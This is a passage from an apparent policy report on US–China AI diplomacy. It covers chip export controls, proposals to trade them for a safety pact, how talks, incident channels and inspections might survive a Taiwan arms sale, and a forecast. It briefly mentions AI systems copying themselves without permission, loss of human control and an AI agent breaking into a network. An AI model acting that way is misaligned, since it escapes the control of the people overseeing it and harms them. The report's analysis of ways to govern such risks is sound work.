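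Others want tighter controls alongside the talks. Domino Theory, a news site, set out the main positions in May 2026. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls under Biden, thinks Beijing sees American interest in talks as a chance to win concessions that would help it catch up. He argues that a larger American lead would let Washington work out the rules it prefers and then press China to adopt them. Anthropic expects that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will release products with less testing, and both governments will hesitate to regulate "for fear of falling behind".

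Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, replied that Anthropic had not explained how closer work on safety could survive the diplomatic damage from tighter controls. Anthropic also competes with the companies it wants to restrict. Events so far fit McGuire's view better than Triolo's, because Beijing went ahead with the Shenzhen summit three days after a serious new restriction. But an American lead may not produce agreement on limits. Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now researches AI policy at the institute GovAI, notes that China appears to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating while behind. If it treats AI the same way, a larger American lead would postpone any limits on computing power.

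Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Washington should consider loosening the chip controls in exchange for a safety pact. He calls them "an act of aggression" and says they did not stop China from building powerful AI. But if the controls achieve little, Beijing has little reason to make concessions to have them removed. In early December Gulf News reported that the latest restrictions had slowed some Chinese models, which suggests that Beijing would concede something and that Washington would be giving up a real advantage. A deal is still possible if Beijing wants the chips more than Washington wants to deny them.

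China could suspend a safety commitment the day after an arms sale and still keep the chips it had received. Washington could reduce this risk by licensing chips in installments, each conditional on the latest inspection. If Beijing then shut inspectors out, it would lose future chips, just as it would have put its companies' New York listings at risk by refusing access to American audit regulators in 2022. But American officials could also hold up an installment over an unrelated dispute.

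A third group wants to keep AI risks out of economic competition. Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, writes that "existential risks can't become bargaining chips". She wants each side to see what the other fears from AI and what it is doing about it, so that suspicion does not become an excuse for recklessness. On the Chinese side, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. Kimmel would leave export controls in the economic channels that already handle them.

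He Lifeng and Bessent run both the economic channel and the AI dialogue, which makes the two harder to keep separate. Beijing does not describe them as separate either. In September its spokesman called communication on AI "integral" to the constructive relationship it wants with Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Separation could still work for incident warnings and testing methods, because neither requires the two sides to discuss how many chips China has. It could not work for limits on computing power, because negotiators would have to agree on how much each country may have, and American export controls already affect China's share.

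MacCarthy suggests a trade that does not involve chips. Each government is moving toward barring the other's models, although Chinese open models have more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. He proposes that a neutral body set standards on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Auditors would test models against these standards before release, and American cloud providers would host only the foreign open models that passed. Chinese companies would have a commercial reason to have their models tested, but they would also have to trust Washington not to withdraw certificates during the next dispute. That would be difficult after four years of export controls.

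### Keeping the talks alive

According to Kimmel, political crises ended some earlier US–China exchanges, officials left other mechanisms unused, and some agreements were unenforceable. In 2015 the two governments promised not to steal commercial secrets by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages", but neither trusted the other to judge intent. The incident channel could have the same problem, since deciding whether an AI agent broke into a network by accident also requires judging intent.

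He recommends starting with a working group on one or two subjects, which would share information before attempting anything harder. He also recommends that leaders endorse the talks publicly to give officials political cover, and that companies and researchers help set the agenda. He thinks treaties are unlikely in the near term.

To choose subjects, he asked seven former American officials and six participants in unofficial AI talks to rate twelve topics. The former officials gave only two a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to find and fix security holes in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. When he combined feasibility with importance, the leading topics also included chemical and biological threats and non-state actors. The sample is small and came largely from his own contacts, and the former officials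 had all served on the American side. He also asked about the chance of progress, not whether talks on a topic would survive a crisis. In 2022 and 2024 Beijing cancelled meetings of officials while its leader kept meeting the American president, so the leaders' endorsement may protect a working group more than its choice of subject does.

Washington also has an intelligence reason to continue the talks. Former American officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) said the talks offer insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read these remarks too, which may make them more guarded.

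Unofficial dialogues have lasted better than official ones. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing began one on AI in October 2019. According to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), it has held twelve rounds, through the pandemic, a trade war, the crisis over Taiwan and two changes of American president. Private foundations pay for it. Its main product is a glossary with parallel American and Chinese definitions of AI terms, published in 2024 and updated in January 2026. Another series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, has met five times since 2023. At its Beijing session, scientists from both countries agreed on technical "red lines", including one against AI systems copying themselves without permission.

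These meetings survive partly because governments would gain little by stopping them. Beijing could keep its scholars at home, since many Chinese institutions in the field have close government ties, but Washington would lose little if it did. The distance from government that helps protect the meetings also limits their usefulness. China Focus finds no mechanism for bringing the glossary's definitions into American standards. The meetings could help define an AI incident, which the September announcements did not do.

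### A large arms sale to Taiwan in 2027

If Trump approved the $14 billion arms package for Taiwan in a single announcement in the spring of 2027, after Washington and Beijing had extended their trade truce, Beijing would probably respond with military exercises and sanctions on American arms companies, as it did in December 2025. Approving the package in smaller parcels, which Taiwan's deputy foreign minister has said is possible, might soften the reaction, but Beijing stopped the nuclear consultations in 2024 over much smaller sales.

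The table gives a rough estimate of the chance that each element would then stop for at least three months. The last three elements do not currently exist, and their figures apply only if the two governments had created them by then.

| Element | Best guide from the past | Chance of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' existing statements | Lima statement, four months after China suspended nuclear talks, 2024 | Under 5% |
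| Dialogue rounds | China's suspension of nuclear consultations, 2024 | 50% |
| Exchanges on testing methods | China's cuts to climate and police cooperation, 2022 | 55% |
| Incident channel | Missile launch notices, which Russia and China continued | 15% |
| Data-center inspections | Russia's refusal of inspectors, 2022 | 60% |
| Remote monitoring of chips | Russia's halt to New START data, 2023 | 40% |
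| Limits on computing power | SALT II after 1980, New START after 2023 | 15% |

Beijing would gain nothing by renouncing a statement that humans should control weapons, because nobody can see whether a military is following it. A wider dispute could more easily block new statements, since they usually need a summit. Beijing's account of the Shenzhen meeting put a warning about Taiwan beside a call for cooperation on AI safety, according to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan*. If a dispute prevented a summit, the leaders would probably issue nothing new on AI for some months.

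The 2024 case is the best guide for the dialogue rounds because the trigger was the same and the meetings were also between officials. The danger is probably a little lower than that case suggests, because Beijing kept the trade talks going after a much larger arms sale in December 2025, and the AI dialogue is now part of those talks. But He Lifeng could drop AI from the agenda without cancelling a meeting, and outsiders might take a while to notice.

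Bessent expects exchanges on testing, which would be easier to stop because Beijing could withdraw its specialists without affecting the trade negotiations. Unofficial meetings would replace some of what the two sides lost.

The incident channel would probably stay open because a warning that one's own AI system has gone wrong, like a missile launch notice, protects the sender from retaliation. Calls are less likely to be answered. Kimmel recalls that the Chinese military did not connect Lloyd Austin's call during the 2023 balloon crisis, even though he used the Defense Telephone Link, a line set up for crises. A senior American who called in the first weeks after the arms sale might well get the same treatment. Written warnings to an office staffed around the clock would avoid the problem because they arrive whether or not a minister wants to talk.

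Inspections of data centers would be the most exposed to wider disputes. Like Russia in 2022, China would be admitting inspectors from a government that was arming its opponent. The estimated chance of a refusal is not higher because an arms sale is much milder than a war. If chip licenses depended on the inspections, that chance might fall to about 30 percent.

Remote monitoring would survive a dispute somewhat better than inspections, because it continues unless someone decides to stop it, whereas an official would have to approve an inspection in the middle of the dispute. Russia did stop sharing New START data, but that was a year into a major war.

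No government in the nuclear cases broke a limit over an outside dispute, so an open breach of compute limits is unlikely. But satellites helped sustain the nuclear limits. If inspections and monitoring stopped together, each government might soon suspect the other of secret training runs, and the compute limits could fail within months without either renouncing them.

### A forecast

The percentages in this paragraph are this report's own judgement and do not come from a survey or model. The AI arrangements will probably follow the pattern of China's military and nuclear talks more closely than that of the American and Soviet treaties. There is about a 65 percent chance that the official dialogue will stop for at least three months by the end of 2028 because of Taiwan, tariffs or chip controls. If it stops, it has about a 75 percent chance of resuming within two years, probably without a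 concession on the original dispute. The incident channel, once it is working, has about an 80 percent chance of staying formally open until the end of 2028.

There is about a 3 percent chance of a binding limit on computing power, checked by foreign inspectors, by then. Beijing has long resisted that kind of openness, and Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation of AI. As long as there are no limits, disputes can stop only talks and warnings. Beijing has stopped talks at least five times, and several events in the next few months could lead it to do so again. Analysts expect the new chip rule, an unfinished tariff deal and the change of power in Congress to test the détente, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

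The strongest case against this forecast is that Beijing may value the AI dialogue more than it ever valued nuclear consultations. China had little to gain from discussing its nuclear arsenal, which was smaller than the American one and partly hidden. The AI dialogue gives China recognition as one of two leading powers, much as SALT did for the Soviet Union, and Moscow went ahead with the 1972 summit even though the United States had mined Haiphong harbor. An AI accident could also harm China regardless of what was happening over Taiwan.

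Beijing's conduct since the chip rule supports this view. It could have retaliated simply by letting its ban on certain mineral exports to the United States return on November 27. Instead, three days before that date, it extended the suspension to January 27, 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Xi also has a reason to want calm in 2027, when he faces a Communist Party congress, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*.

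These are good reasons not to put the chance of an interruption above 65 percent. But the restraint has lasted only a few weeks, and a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry told Hindustan Times that action was still possible and that "we do have many options". Beijing also cut off climate and narcotics cooperation in 2022, even though climate change and narcotics threatened both countries too. If the AI dialogue met on schedule within three months of a large arms sale to Taiwan, the forecast would probably be too pessimistic.
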